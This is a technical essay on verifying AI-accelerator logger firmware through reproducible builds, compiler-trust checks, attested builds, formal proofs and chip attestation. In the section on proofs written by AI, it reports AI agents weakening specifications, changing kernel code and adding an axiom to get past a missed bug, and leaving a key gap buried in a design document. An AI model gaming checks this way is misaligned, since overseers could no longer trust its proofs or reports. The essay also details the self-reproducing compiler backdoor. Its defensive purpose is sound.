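Firmware can be highly reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project regularly tests Coreboot, open-source firmware that starts up laptops and other computers, by building each image twice. On 9 November 2026, all 151 images it built were reproducible, according to the project's *Reproducible Coreboot*.

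The two builds ran with different computer names, time zones, languages, search paths, default file permissions and reported versions of Linux. Much else was the same, including the date, processor type, file system and compiler, and the project expects more variation in practice. The test also leaves out payloads, the programs that coreboot starts when it finishes. The result therefore shows that coreboot's developers have removed the common sources of difference. It provides no evidence about whether the compiler was corrupted, because both builds used the same one. To help outsiders repeat the build with the same tools, the project publishes digests for the source code of the compiler and its supporting libraries.

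An image with a perfect score can also contain a closed component. If a build copies a vendor's closed binary into the image, it copies the same bytes every time, so the image reproduces without anyone learning where those bytes came from.

Large collections of ordinary software can also reach high rates of reproducibility. Malka and Engelen cite a study that found more than 90% of over 80,000 packages in the Nix collection to be reproducible.

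Results are much worse for software that runs in secure enclaves, which depends on reproducible builds more than most software does. An enclave attests to the digest of its code, and a customer can connect that digest to the published source only by rebuilding the code from that source. In September 2026 Wilde and colleagues reported on 115 such deployments, 95 from a public list of open-source projects for Intel's SGX enclaves and 21 from the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft and Google, with one project in both.

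Wilde and colleagues found that 88 of the 115 lacked either public source code or a published reference to compare with, so outsiders couldn't check them. They tried to build the other 27 from the public instructions. Two wouldn't compile because they relied on software that was no longer available. Seven gave the right digest, including the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. The researchers then wrote to the developers of the rest and, with their help, reproduced three more.

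Ten of the 115 were therefore reproducible, or just under 9%. Among the 27 that an outsider could test, the rate was 37%, which is probably a fairer measure of the developers' technical skill. About a quarter of the sample was academic work, none of it reproducible, and researchers have less reason to care about reproducibility than companies selling a secure service.

The three late successes needed only small pieces of information. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for shared ledgers, matched once its developers revealed the directory where they built it. Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in enclaves, did not match on the version of Linux named in its documentation but did on another. In either case, an inspector might have suspected tampering even though the mismatch came from a line missing from the vendor's documentation.

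Reproducibility varied noticeably with the choice of build tools. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used strict tools such as Nix and Bazel were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable main build system. Seven is a small group, and developers who choose strict tools presumably already care more about reproducibility.

### Why developers don't bother

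Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Five called reproducibility essential for security, but only one described it as a priority in their own project, and eight gave it little or no priority. One said that companies know about the problem but don't want to spend staff time on it.

Six developers said they didn't control the whole build, which was the most common complaint. Another team might run the build machines, and outside libraries change without warning. Some developers hadn't realised that reproducible builds mattered, and several thought "reproducible" meant that other researchers could repeat their published results. The one developer who prioritised reproducible builds said that customers were keen at first but lost interest when they learned how much work it took to verify a build, and many then settled for a ticked box instead of verification.

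Making a build reproducible seems to take modest effort for a chip company. One developer's employer assigned a full-time engineer, who made an existing product reproducible in five to six weeks. Another developer estimated that reproducibility took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. These figures are two people's recollections, and a project the size of Nvidia's closed GPU firmware could take much more work. A 3,000-line logger without outside libraries should take less.

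One developer pointed out that outsiders can't rebuild a security fix until they have its source, but publishing the source shows attackers the flaw before every user has installed the fix. Under an agreement between governments, the vendor could address this by giving them the source in confidence a few weeks before publishing it. Any of them might use the flaw in the meantime, so the period should be short.

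Vendors have little reason to do this work if their customers only want to meet a compliance requirement. An inspector can give vendors a reason by rejecting log entries from firmware that the inspector cannot rebuild from source.

### Caliptra's release digests

*Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026) added a table of every official ROM and firmware release to the Caliptra project's public code repository in April 2026. Each row gives the version and the exact source revision. ROM rows also list digests for two variants, with and without diagnostic messages. Firmware rows list separate digests for the first mutable code and the runtime.

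An inspector needs that much detail because chip makers can combine different versions. For example, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists runtime version 1.1 as compatible with ROM version 1.0. A foreign government can use the table to check that the file it downloaded is the one the project released, and can compare the listed value with its own build.

The Caliptra project took the digests from binaries it had already released. If someone had tampered with the project's build machine, the table would list the digest of the tampered file. To rule this out, an outsider has to check out the listed revision, build the ROM and get the same digest. Most of what this requires is available, since the source is public and the project marks the revision for each release. No outsider seems to have publicly reported an exact match, so for now the inspector should treat exact rebuilding of Caliptra's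 ROM as plausible but undemonstrated.

Tillitis makes an open-source USB security key. For a 2024 version of the key, the company's *Release Notes* (2022) list the container to build in and the digest that a clean build should produce. The build uses generic values in place of each key's own secret and identity, so nobody needs a real secret to repeat it. Caliptra could easily add a container name and digest to each release, and several governments could then publish the results of their own builds.

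Governments should rebuild the ROM first, and do so before manufacture, while a mismatch can still stop production. Even an exact match does not show whether a particular chip contains that ROM or has loaded that firmware.

### The compromised compiler

In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system that a compiler could hide a trapdoor in the programs it compiled. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one, so a compromised compiler could pass the trapdoor on to later versions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, demonstrated this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

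An attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a target, such as the program that checks passwords. The attacker then adds a second change that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes the changes from the source. The compiler binary still contains them and will insert them into every new compiler it builds from the clean source.

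According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Such an attack can also start outside the compiler. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed that one can spread through a whole Linux distribution.

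An attacker who wanted to corrupt an AI chip's logger this way would need access to the compiler binary that all the parties use and a rough idea of the logger's source. Intelligence agencies could probably get both. They might still prefer to hide a flaw in the logger's source, because that is less work, but the compiler becomes a more attractive target as source review improves.

### Checking one compiler with another

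The governments could not check the logger by compiling it with different compilers and comparing the images, because even compilers that haven't been tampered with translate the same source into different instructions. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, avoids this problem by testing the compiler instead of the logger.

Let A be the suspect compiler's binary and S the source that supposedly produced it. Let T be a second, independent compiler, and write c(S, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from S. The tester begins by confirming that A can reproduce itself:

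c(S, A) = A

A corrupted compiler passes this check too, so it shows only that the build is repeatable. The tester then compiles S with the second compiler to get a new binary B, and uses B to compile S again:

B = c(S, T)

c(S, B) = A ?

B will not look like A, because T translates code in its own way. But both are supposed to be translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way, including when they compile S. If A is clean, compiling S with B will produce a binary identical to A. If A contains something that isn't in S, B and its output will lack it, and the comparison will fail. A cannot interfere, because the tester never runs it while producing B or B's output.

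The compiler T can be slow, and it can even contain backdoors, as long as they don't react to S in the same way as the one in A. T must interpret the language as A does, and the compiler that S describes must give the same output every time. China could use a compiler written by its own engineers as T, and Brazil could use an old one from an original disc. An attacker would then have to corrupt both of these compilers as well as A, and one of them might be older than A.

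Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler called tcc, with the widely used GCC as the second compiler. The binaries didn't match at first, and tracing the difference to two innocent bugs took considerable effort. Tcc mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, which made some instructions longer than necessary. It also stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space and left the last two bytes unset, so they held whatever was in memory. With both bugs patched, the digests matched.

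Passing the test means only that the compiler's binary matches its source. Somebody still has to read that source, and reading the latest version may not be enough. An attacker could put the self-copying code into the source of one release and remove it from the next, because the compiler's binary would by then copy it into later versions. For each release, the tester therefore has to repeat the test or examine every change. The attacker could also corrupt another part of the system, such as the linker or the operating system. Wheeler proposes treating all the software on the build machine as A and rebuilding everything, which is sound but takes much more work.

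Wheeler says the result is more like a legal case than a mathematical proof, because each additional independent compiler strengthens the evidence without making it certain. He also suggests that governments could run such tests and publish the digests. The source need not be public. A vendor that showed its code only in a reading room could let visitors rebuild it there and take home the digest.

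The method works better for languages with many compilers. C has dozens, but Rust, the language of Caliptra's firmware, has few that are independent of the main one. A vendor writing a logger has to weigh Rust's protection from memory errors against C's easier compiler checks. For a 3,000-line logger with no memory allocation, C might be the better choice, particularly if someone also proves the code free of memory errors.

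### Growing a compiler from 357 bytes

The governments could also avoid relying on anyone else's compiler binary by building a compiler up from a tiny program. Linux distributions are normally built from a set of ready-made programs, including a compiler. The Guix project, which develops a Linux distribution and package manager, puts the usual size of this set at about 250 MB, which is next to impossible to audit. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that the project had reduced the program at the root of its own build process to 357 bytes.

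The 357-byte program, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores the comments between them and writes out the corresponding bytes. Its own source is therefore a list of its bytes with an explanation of each. The bytes take up 23 lines when printed 16 to a line, and an engineer with the processor's manual could check all of them in a day or so.

Hex0 then builds a slightly more capable tool from readable source, and that tool builds the next. After several steps, this produces a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds Mes, a program of about 5,000 lines, which runs a fuller C compiler. The chain continues with tcc, then a version of GCC from around 2000, then newer versions of GCC. More than 22,000 packages now depend on this chain.

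Guix had not removed every binary when it made the announcement. A 25 MiB program, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0, still ran the early steps of the build, and the Linux kernel underneath is another large binary. The chain also worked only on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. That matters less for a logger, because a compiler on an x86 machine can produce code for other processors, such as a RISC-V core.

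A similar project, StageX, starts from 181 hand-written bytes. According to *bootstrapping journey*, several maintainers build each stage separately and compare the digests. This applies the three-government example to the compiler, and states could do the same with maintainers they chose themselves.

Bootstrapping removes hidden binaries, but someone still has to read the compiler's source, and an attacker could try to hide code in the millions of lines of a modern version of GCC. The governments would have less to read if they compiled the logger with a much smaller compiler. Small compilers produce slower code, but it would be fast enough for a logger that writes one entry an hour. A small, bootstrapped compiler would also be a good choice for T in Wheeler's test.

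### Attested builds

Some companies have proposed using hardware to attest to how a binary was built, so that nobody has to repeat the build. One example is Kettle, a system from Confidential.ai that two of its developers describe in *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026).

Kettle runs the build in a virtual machine with encrypted memory, such as one protected by AMD's SEV. It produces a document that records the source revision, libraries, tools, environment and digest of the finished binary. It then passes the document's digest to the processor, which includes it in a signed attestation of the software that started the virtual machine. Anyone who receives the binary can check the signature and compare a few digests in moments.

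Kettle avoids the hardest part of reproducible builds. It can record which source a binary came from even if the build embeds the time or a random number and so gives a different binary on each run. The source can also stay secret from the company that owns the computer. Somebody still has to rebuild Kettle's own environment from its public code at least once, in the ordinary way, before trusting the rest.

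| | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider checks | Repeats the build and compares digests | Verifies a signature and compares digests |
| Who needs the source | Everyone who repeats the build | Only the build environment |
| Must the output be identical each time? | Yes | No |
| Whom the outsider must trust | Its own computer and the makers of the build tools | AMD or Intel, and the makers of the build tools |
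| Effect of a corrupted compiler | A corrupted binary that everyone reproduces | A corrupted binary with a valid attestation |

A distrustful government would have difficulty trusting the signature. Arko and Asad list AMD or Intel, the security firmware in their processors, and the keys that sign attestations among the things a user has to trust. Whoever controls those keys could sign a record of a build that never happened. A Chinese inspector trying to avoid relying on Nvidia's assurances would end up relying on AMD's or Intel's, and all three companies answer to the US government.

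Kettle also doesn't protect against attacks by someone who can probe the memory or disturb the processor's power supply. That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about a cloud company's administrators. But if the vendor builds its firmware on its own premises, the party that the inspector suspects has unlimited physical access to the machine.

Governments have little reason to accept these conditions for a small logger, because each can rebuild it in minutes. Attested builds make more sense for the tens of megabytes of closed firmware elsewhere on the accelerator, which Nvidia is unlikely to let others compile. With attested builds, a host that already trusts AMD or Intel processors with its data could at least learn that every customer's copy came from the same recorded source revision.

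## Formal proofs about small firmware components

Rebuilding the logger shows which source code it came from, but that code could still contain a trigger that every reviewer missed. Formal verification can rule out such triggers by producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification for every possible input, including those nobody would think to test.

Suppose a programmer makes the logger record half the counter's value whenever the inspector's 32-byte random number equals a secret value. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so testers would almost certainly never try the right one. A proof that the entry always contains the counter's value covers all of them, and nobody could complete it while the trigger was in the code. The proof would fail whether the flaw was deliberate or accidental, a distinction that the reviewers of Huawei's code could rarely make.

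### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

A proof about code requires a specification, which states in a formal language what the code must do, and a model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. The proof is a long series of steps showing that the code, run on the modeled machine, meets the specification. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules of logic.

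Finding the steps of a formal proof can take years, but a simple program can check them. The core of the proof assistant HOL Light is only about 400 lines long. An American vendor could therefore publish a proof about its logger, and China could check it with a program written by its own engineers. A false step would fail the check even if the proof came from a careless or hostile person or an AI system. Two correct checkers will always give the same result for the same proof, whereas human reviewers often disagree, as Caliptra's maintainers did.

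Both governments would still have to read the specification and the machine model, because a proof checker can't verify that the specification describes what the parties want or that the model describes how the chip works.

Some verification tools require users to trust more code than others. F*, a language that several of the projects below use, passes many proof steps to Z3, an automated solver from Microsoft with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and accepts its answers without checking them separately. A government that wanted to trust as little code as possible would prefer a proof assistant with a small core, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean.

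### A specification for the logger

The logger stores the next index n, the digest d of the last entry, and its signing key k. Each request brings a random number r from the inspector, and the counter supplies a count c. The specification of an append could be this short:

- If n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, refuse the request and change nothing.
- Otherwise, form E = (n, r, c, d), replace n with n + 1 and d with H(E), and output E and Sign(k, E).

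The parties would want proofs of three properties:

1. Each append raises the index by one, includes the digest of the previous entry and records the value read from the counter.
2. The logger never signs two different entries with the same index.
3. The logger's outputs depend only on n, d, k, r and c.

To state the third property exactly, let m stand for everything else on the chip, such as the host's model weights, and let "out" be the signals on every wire leaving the logger. Then for any two values m and m′:

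out(n, d, k, r, c, m) = out(n, d, k, r, c, m′)

If "out" includes the clock cycle on which each signal appears, the property also rules out leaks through timing.

The first two properties protect the inspector. The first prevents the logger from halving the count for certain serial numbers. The second prevents a host from getting a second version of an embarrassing entry or giving two inspectors different histories. The third protects the host, because the logger would behave identically whatever model the chip was running. The first property also protects the host, since an inflated count could lead to a false accusation.

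The third property alone would still allow the logger to publish its own key, or to switch off the accelerator when r matched a secret value, because k and r are both permitted inputs. The specification prevents this by fixing the output exactly, so the host should make sure that the specification lists every outgoing wire. The signature scheme must also allow only one valid signature per entry, to close the hidden channel in signatures.

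In outline, the proof of the second property relies on the claim that every entry signed so far has an index below n and no two have the same index. This is true at the start, when there are no entries. An append signs an entry with index n, which no earlier entry has, and then raises n by one, so the claim remains true. Without the check for the largest value, n would eventually return to zero, and the proof would fail at the append step. A host could never reach 2⁶⁴ entries in practice, but with a 32-bit index, a host requesting a thousand entries a second would return n to zero in about 50 days.

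Power cuts make the proof harder. If the logger released an entry before saving the new index, the host could cut the power before the save and get a different entry signed with the same index. The logger should therefore save the entry and the new state together, then sign and release the entry. If the power fails after the save, the logger can sign the saved entry again when it restarts. The second property allows this because it forbids only two *different* entries with the same index.

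### seL4 and DICE⋆

The best-known proof about low-level code concerns seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core that keeps programs apart). According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years in total, including the development of new tools. At the same ratios, a 3,000-line logger would need 80,000 lines of proof and ten person-years, but it could need less because a logger does much less than a kernel and the tools now exist.

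The seL4 project proved that its kernel's C code implements the specification and does nothing more. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the binary behaves as the C code does. If a compromised compiler inserted a backdoor, the tool could not match the binary to the C code. An inspector with such a proof would not have to trust the compiler, although the tool relies partly on solvers such as Z3.

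The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009, despite years of testing and use. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the same kernel, including the start-up code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own count, but it is what one would expect if the proofs work and programmers make mistakes.

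*DICE⋆*, by Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, verified code much closer to a logger's. DICE is an industry standard for starting a chip so that each piece of code takes the digest of the next before running it. Caliptra also uses it. The verified first stage is 205 lines of C, generated from 533 lines of F* that include the specification and proof. The second stage, which creates keys and certificates, is 5,051 lines of C generated from 24,241 lines of F*.

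Tao and colleagues proved that the code follows the standard, makes no memory errors, and never lets a secret affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they access. A workstation can recheck everything except the underlying libraries in about 12 minutes. About two-thirds of the second stage's F* source handles the certificate format, whose fields vary in length. A logger with a fixed 88-byte entry layout would avoid nearly all of that work.

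The proof leaves out 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly, including the code that reads the chip's secret and then erases it from memory. That is four times as much C as the verified first stage contains. An inspector told only that a chip had "verified boot code" might not realise that the proof leaves this code out.

### From a 40-line specification to a circuit

Hardware security modules (HSMs) are devices that keep secret keys and use them to sign messages, so they are the existing devices most similar to a logger. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich) introduced Knox, a system for proving that an HSM's software and circuit together meet a specification and leak no information beyond what the specification allows.

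The definition of "leak nothing else" compares two situations. In the first, an attacker sends any signals to the real device and watches its output wires at every clock cycle. In the second, the attacker does the same with an imitation that lacks the device's secrets and can only query the specification. If there is an imitation that the attacker cannot distinguish from the real device, then the attacker learns nothing from the wires beyond the specification's answers.

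Knox could not handle the public-key signatures that a logger needs. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presented Parfait, which removed this limit by dividing the proof into stages, from the specification through C and assembly to the circuit. The team used Parfait to verify a signing device against a specification of about 40 lines. The device has 2,300 lines of software, and its processor and surrounding hardware comprise 13,500 lines of circuit code.

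The specification includes a 64-bit counter that supplies a different number for each signature, and the device stops signing once the counter reaches its maximum. The device saves its new state before it sends a response. It keeps two copies of the state and changes a single flag to switch between them, so a power cut can't leave it with a mix of the two. A designer could turn this into a logger by replacing the message with a log entry and adding the index and digest.

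The software and its proof total about 500 lines, and the hardware proof about 310, excluding the framework and existing libraries. Checking the signing device on its main processor took 80 hours of computing. Moving the proof to a second processor took a developer two hours. The verified device makes about one signature per second, several times fewer than commercial products, but a logger needs only one per hour.

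The proof for the main processor covers a slightly altered version of Ibex, from the OpenTitan project, with its multiplier replaced and one kind of reset removed. Athalye and colleagues also connected the stages with some arguments on paper, which no proof checker has examined. An inspector would want machine-checked versions of these, because experts have to review paper arguments themselves.

### Bugs beside verified cryptography

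A logger can take its hashing and signing code from an existing verified library such as HACL*, which DICE⋆ and Parfait both use. HACL* consists of 245,000 lines of F*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* by Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography. Cryspen acknowledges that HACL* has had several bugs in nine years of use.

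Cryspen's own libraries came into dispute in 2026. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) described 13 vulnerabilities in two of them, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that no proof covered. One was a byte-order error between different processors, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's new quantum-resistant protocol. Another was an integer overflow that could make the library reuse a nonce, a number that an encryption scheme must use only once. A similar mistake would make a logger sign two different entries with the same index.

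Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs, replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". That defence is compatible with Kobeissi's findings for the nine bugs in unverified code. It would do little to reassure an inspector, because a false count does the same harm whether the bug behind it is in verified or unverified code.

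By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had extended the tally to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and listed wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so adding a false one could lead it to accept a proof that a dishonest logger is honest. Inspectors should ask for a list of every axiom and refuse any they can't justify.

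Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, also found gaps in hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* for verification. The proof is about the translation, so if the translation differs from the original Rust, the Rust could contain a bug even though it appears to have been verified. Caliptra's firmware is also written in Rust, and anyone who verified it this way would have to trust the translator or prove it correct. A proof about the binary does not depend on the translator.

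### What the proofs assume about the chip

A logger with a correct proof could still fail if other parts of the accelerator broke the proof's assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists one such assumption, that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. An accelerator's other firmware could overwrite a logger's memory in the same way, so the designers would also have to prove that nothing else can write to it.

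The seL4 proof about keeping secrets also doesn't cover information that programs could infer from timing, only information that one program could leave in the kernel's memory for another. Parfait covers timing down to the clock cycle but excludes physical measurements such as power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. That exclusion is reasonable for a device in a locked room but weak for a chip that the host controls, because a skilled host might recover the key by measuring the power that the signing circuit draws, and then forge entries while the logger still met its specification.

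A proof about the processor's circuit can replace some assumptions about the hardware. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof that the Ibex design and the formal specification of the RISC-V instruction set produce the same sequence of memory operations when given equivalent inputs. The proof has exceptions, mainly in how Ibex fetches instructions and in cases the specification leaves open. The check takes less than 45 minutes on a good computer.

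lowRISC originally needed a commercial program for this but now uses only open-source tools. That matters if the inspector is Chinese, because the US government blocked sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks in 2025. A proof is much less useful to an inspector who can't get the program that checks it.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) used a commercial tool on CHERIoT-Ibex, a Microsoft variant of the processor with extra memory protection, and found about 30 bugs. Four of them broke a rule that this protection depends on. Microsoft had already published the design, so formal checks can find serious faults that remain after publication. Neither proof shows that a finished chip matches the design.

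Caliptra has had formal checks, but they are narrower than the proofs for seL4 or Parfait. Bryankel writes that independent companies carry out formal property verification on it. Engineers write individual rules, such as "software can never read this key", and a tool searches for any sequence of signals that breaks them, so the result covers only those rules. Bryankel lists this work among checks on the circuit design, but the 34 flaws that MacDonald and colleagues counted were in firmware changes. An inspector should ask for the list of rules and for separate proofs about the ROM, where a flaw let altered firmware run under an approved digest.

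### Proofs written by AI

The usual reason for not verifying firmware was the cost, which fell sharply in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported an AI system that proved up to 77.6% of the statements it attempted from seL4. Experts working with the system wrote 71.1% less of the proof themselves.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan and Kan let a general coding agent choose how to write its proofs. Their software accepted a proof only if Coq's kernel accepted it, and rejected any attempt that silently dropped something the agent was supposed to prove. With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent proved all 318 statements in a library where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

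Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified a whole operating-system kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly that was not designed for verification. AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof and specification, and tools generated another 330,000. The project took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers and the researchers' time. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 25 person-years for seL4.

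The theorem is about the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers start-up, several processor cores running at once, and power failures. While writing the proof, the researchers and their agents found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in a tool that translates the model.

The proof covers less of what a host would want, because it does not show that one program can't learn another's secrets, the equivalent of the logger's third property. The best precedent for that is still Parfait, from 2024, which deals with a much simpler device.

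| | seL4 | DICE⋆ | Parfait signing device | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proof reach the binary? | On some processors | No, it ends at the C code | Yes, and the circuit | Yes |
| Does it cover start-up code? | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Does it rule out leaks of secrets? | Through stored data | Through outputs, and through which instructions and addresses the code uses | Through any output wire, including timing | No |
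| Does it cover power measurements? | No | No | No | No |

AI agents also changed how proofs go wrong. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same file, agents often weakened a specification to make it easier to prove. One agent missed a bug, then changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past it. In the worst case, which concerned power failures, the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover what happened to saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

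A proof about a logger would repeat this mistake if it assumed that the index always survives a power cut. The checker would accept the proof, even though a host could cut the power and get two entries with the same index. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected their theorem, but a vendor that wanted such a gap would have no reason to mention it.

Governments can also use AI to recheck updates quickly. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel's source, addresses moved throughout the binary and broke many proofs. Agents repaired them in a median of 35 minutes. An agreement could therefore require a new proof with every firmware update, which would have been unrealistic when human experts had to make the repairs.

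Using two different checkers would be sensible. Rocq's developers keep a list of past bugs that could have let it accept false statements, and a hostile vendor might use AI to look for new ones. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate it into Lean. The translation was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check. A vendor that supplied proofs in both Rocq and Lean would need to exploit a bug in each checker to get a false theorem accepted.

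### Agreeing on the specification

For a small logger, writing the proof will probably soon be easier than agreeing on what to prove. If proof time scales with code length, a 3,000-line logger would take about six weeks, based on the time xv6 took, and a logger does far less at once than xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at completing proofs but bad at choosing the concepts to use in a specification. Changing an existing specification was the slowest part of the work because each change affected many other files.

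People still have a manageable amount to read. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the RISC-V model, and no one has to read the proof. A logger's theorem should need far fewer definitions of its own. But Parfait's 40-line specification relies on HACL*'s cryptographic definitions, and a reviewer would have to read those as well. The winner of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest hid a flaw by making one name mean two things, and someone could try the same trick in a specification.

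Reading the machine model won't reveal every error in it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, a real circuit board, a simulated processor and their own model, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but in one, the model assumed that a disk handled requests in order when the emulated disk did not. Each government should run tests like these on actual accelerators, since a proof based on an inaccurate model could miss behaviour that a host exploits.

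Some disputes would be about what counts as an operation. Accelerators often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one step. This conventionally counts as two operations, but a specification could define it as one. An accelerator that did 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations would then report 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and every proof would still hold. The parties would also have to decide whether a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and how to count multiplications by zero that the circuits skip. A proof checker can't settle these definitions, and vendors and hosts have money at stake in them.

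The governments could write separate specifications. The inspector could write the requirements for truthful entries, the host could write the limits on what leaves the chip, and the vendor could prove that the logger meets both. If the specifications conflicted, an AI agent could look for an input on which they required different outputs, giving the negotiators a concrete case to discuss. Each government could also run the other's specification on sample inputs, including power cuts and the largest possible index, and ask for a proof that the assumptions allow these cases.

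They would have to do this only once for each version of the specification, and a logger with one simple job should rarely need a new specification. The vendor could then change the code as often as it liked, provided each new binary came with a proof of the same theorem.

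## Confirming what a chip runs and who can change it

A proof about the logger applies to one exact binary, and a host could load a different one to change what gets reported. Attestation lets an inspector check remotely which binary a chip has loaded. This addresses the third of the inspector's four claims, but the inspector must trust the vendor on several points.

### One check, step by step

The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number r. When the chip started, its security hardware computed a digest of each piece of firmware before running it. It now puts those digests, h₁ to hₘ, into a report with r, and signs the report with an attestation key a that should never leave the chip:

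R = (r, h₁, …, hₘ), signature = Sign(a, R)

The host can't reuse an old report, because it would contain an old random number. The inspector verifies the report's signature, follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the vendor's root certificate, and checks that the vendor has not revoked any of those certificates. The inspector then compares each digest with its reference value.

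A dishonest host could pass all these checks by keeping one accelerator with the approved firmware and forwarding to it the challenges meant for a thousand others. Trask and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their enclave, which creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its report. A logger could do the same with the key that signs its entries. A good report would then apply only to entries signed with that key, so each accelerator would need its own.

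### Nvidia's reference values and Nvidia's verdict

On Nvidia's H100, a dedicated security processor appears to produce the report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and only this processor can read it. The researchers inferred much of this from patents and intercepted messages, because the GPU's side of the process is closed.

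Nvidia also supplies the reference values, in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. It generates these files when it builds the driver and vBIOS, signs them, and distributes them from its own servers. They cover the firmware, the hardware configuration, the GPU's state after start-up, and some proprietary data that Nvidia describes only as "opaque".

Nvidia usually makes the comparison too. The customer's software sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand.

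A second company's attestation service may still rely on the chip maker's own checks. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests to a server's main processor and its GPUs together. Intel checks the processor's report, but by default it forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and copies the answer into its own signed result. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia supplied the findings that the random number matched, the signature was valid, debugging was off and the firmware agreed with both manifests. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result.

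An inspector also needs to know which bytes each digest covers. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the "driver" check still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. Someone replied that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. That would be acceptable for a logger, since the host's driver can stay outside the trusted code. The developer also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the thread closed without an answer.

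### An inspector with its own verifier

Customers can already run the comparison on their own computers, but the local program still gets manifests and certificate status from Nvidia's servers, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel's local option has the same dependence. A local verifier prevents Nvidia from returning a false pass, but Nvidia could still issue a manifest that lists the digest of a special firmware version.

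To prevent that, the inspector has to get the reference values from its own rebuild. In Trask and colleagues' design, each participant runs its own verifier, without relying on a central service or anyone else's verdict. A participant can rebuild the software or ask someone it trusts to do so, and one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. If China rebuilt a logger's firmware this way and the vendor signed a second binary for a favoured host, that host's chips would report a digest that didn't match China's, and China could reject their log entries.

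China couldn't do this for Nvidia's closed firmware. It could record the digests and compare them across many GPUs, but it would learn only that the GPUs had loaded the same unknown code.

| Step | What the inspector must believe when using Nvidia's remote service | What it must still believe with its own rebuild and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The chip measures its firmware | The ROM and security hardware compute the digests honestly | The same |
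| The chip signs the report | Nobody has a copy of the chip's secret | The same |
| The inspector checks the certificates | Nvidia certifies only real chips and is truthful about revocations | Nvidia certified only real chips |
| Someone compares the digests | Nvidia's manifests list only approved firmware | Nothing more about Nvidia |
| Someone gives a verdict | Nvidia's service reports the result honestly | Nothing more about Nvidia |

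The table's first row is a real risk, as Caliptra showed when a ROM flaw let altered firmware run under the approved digest.

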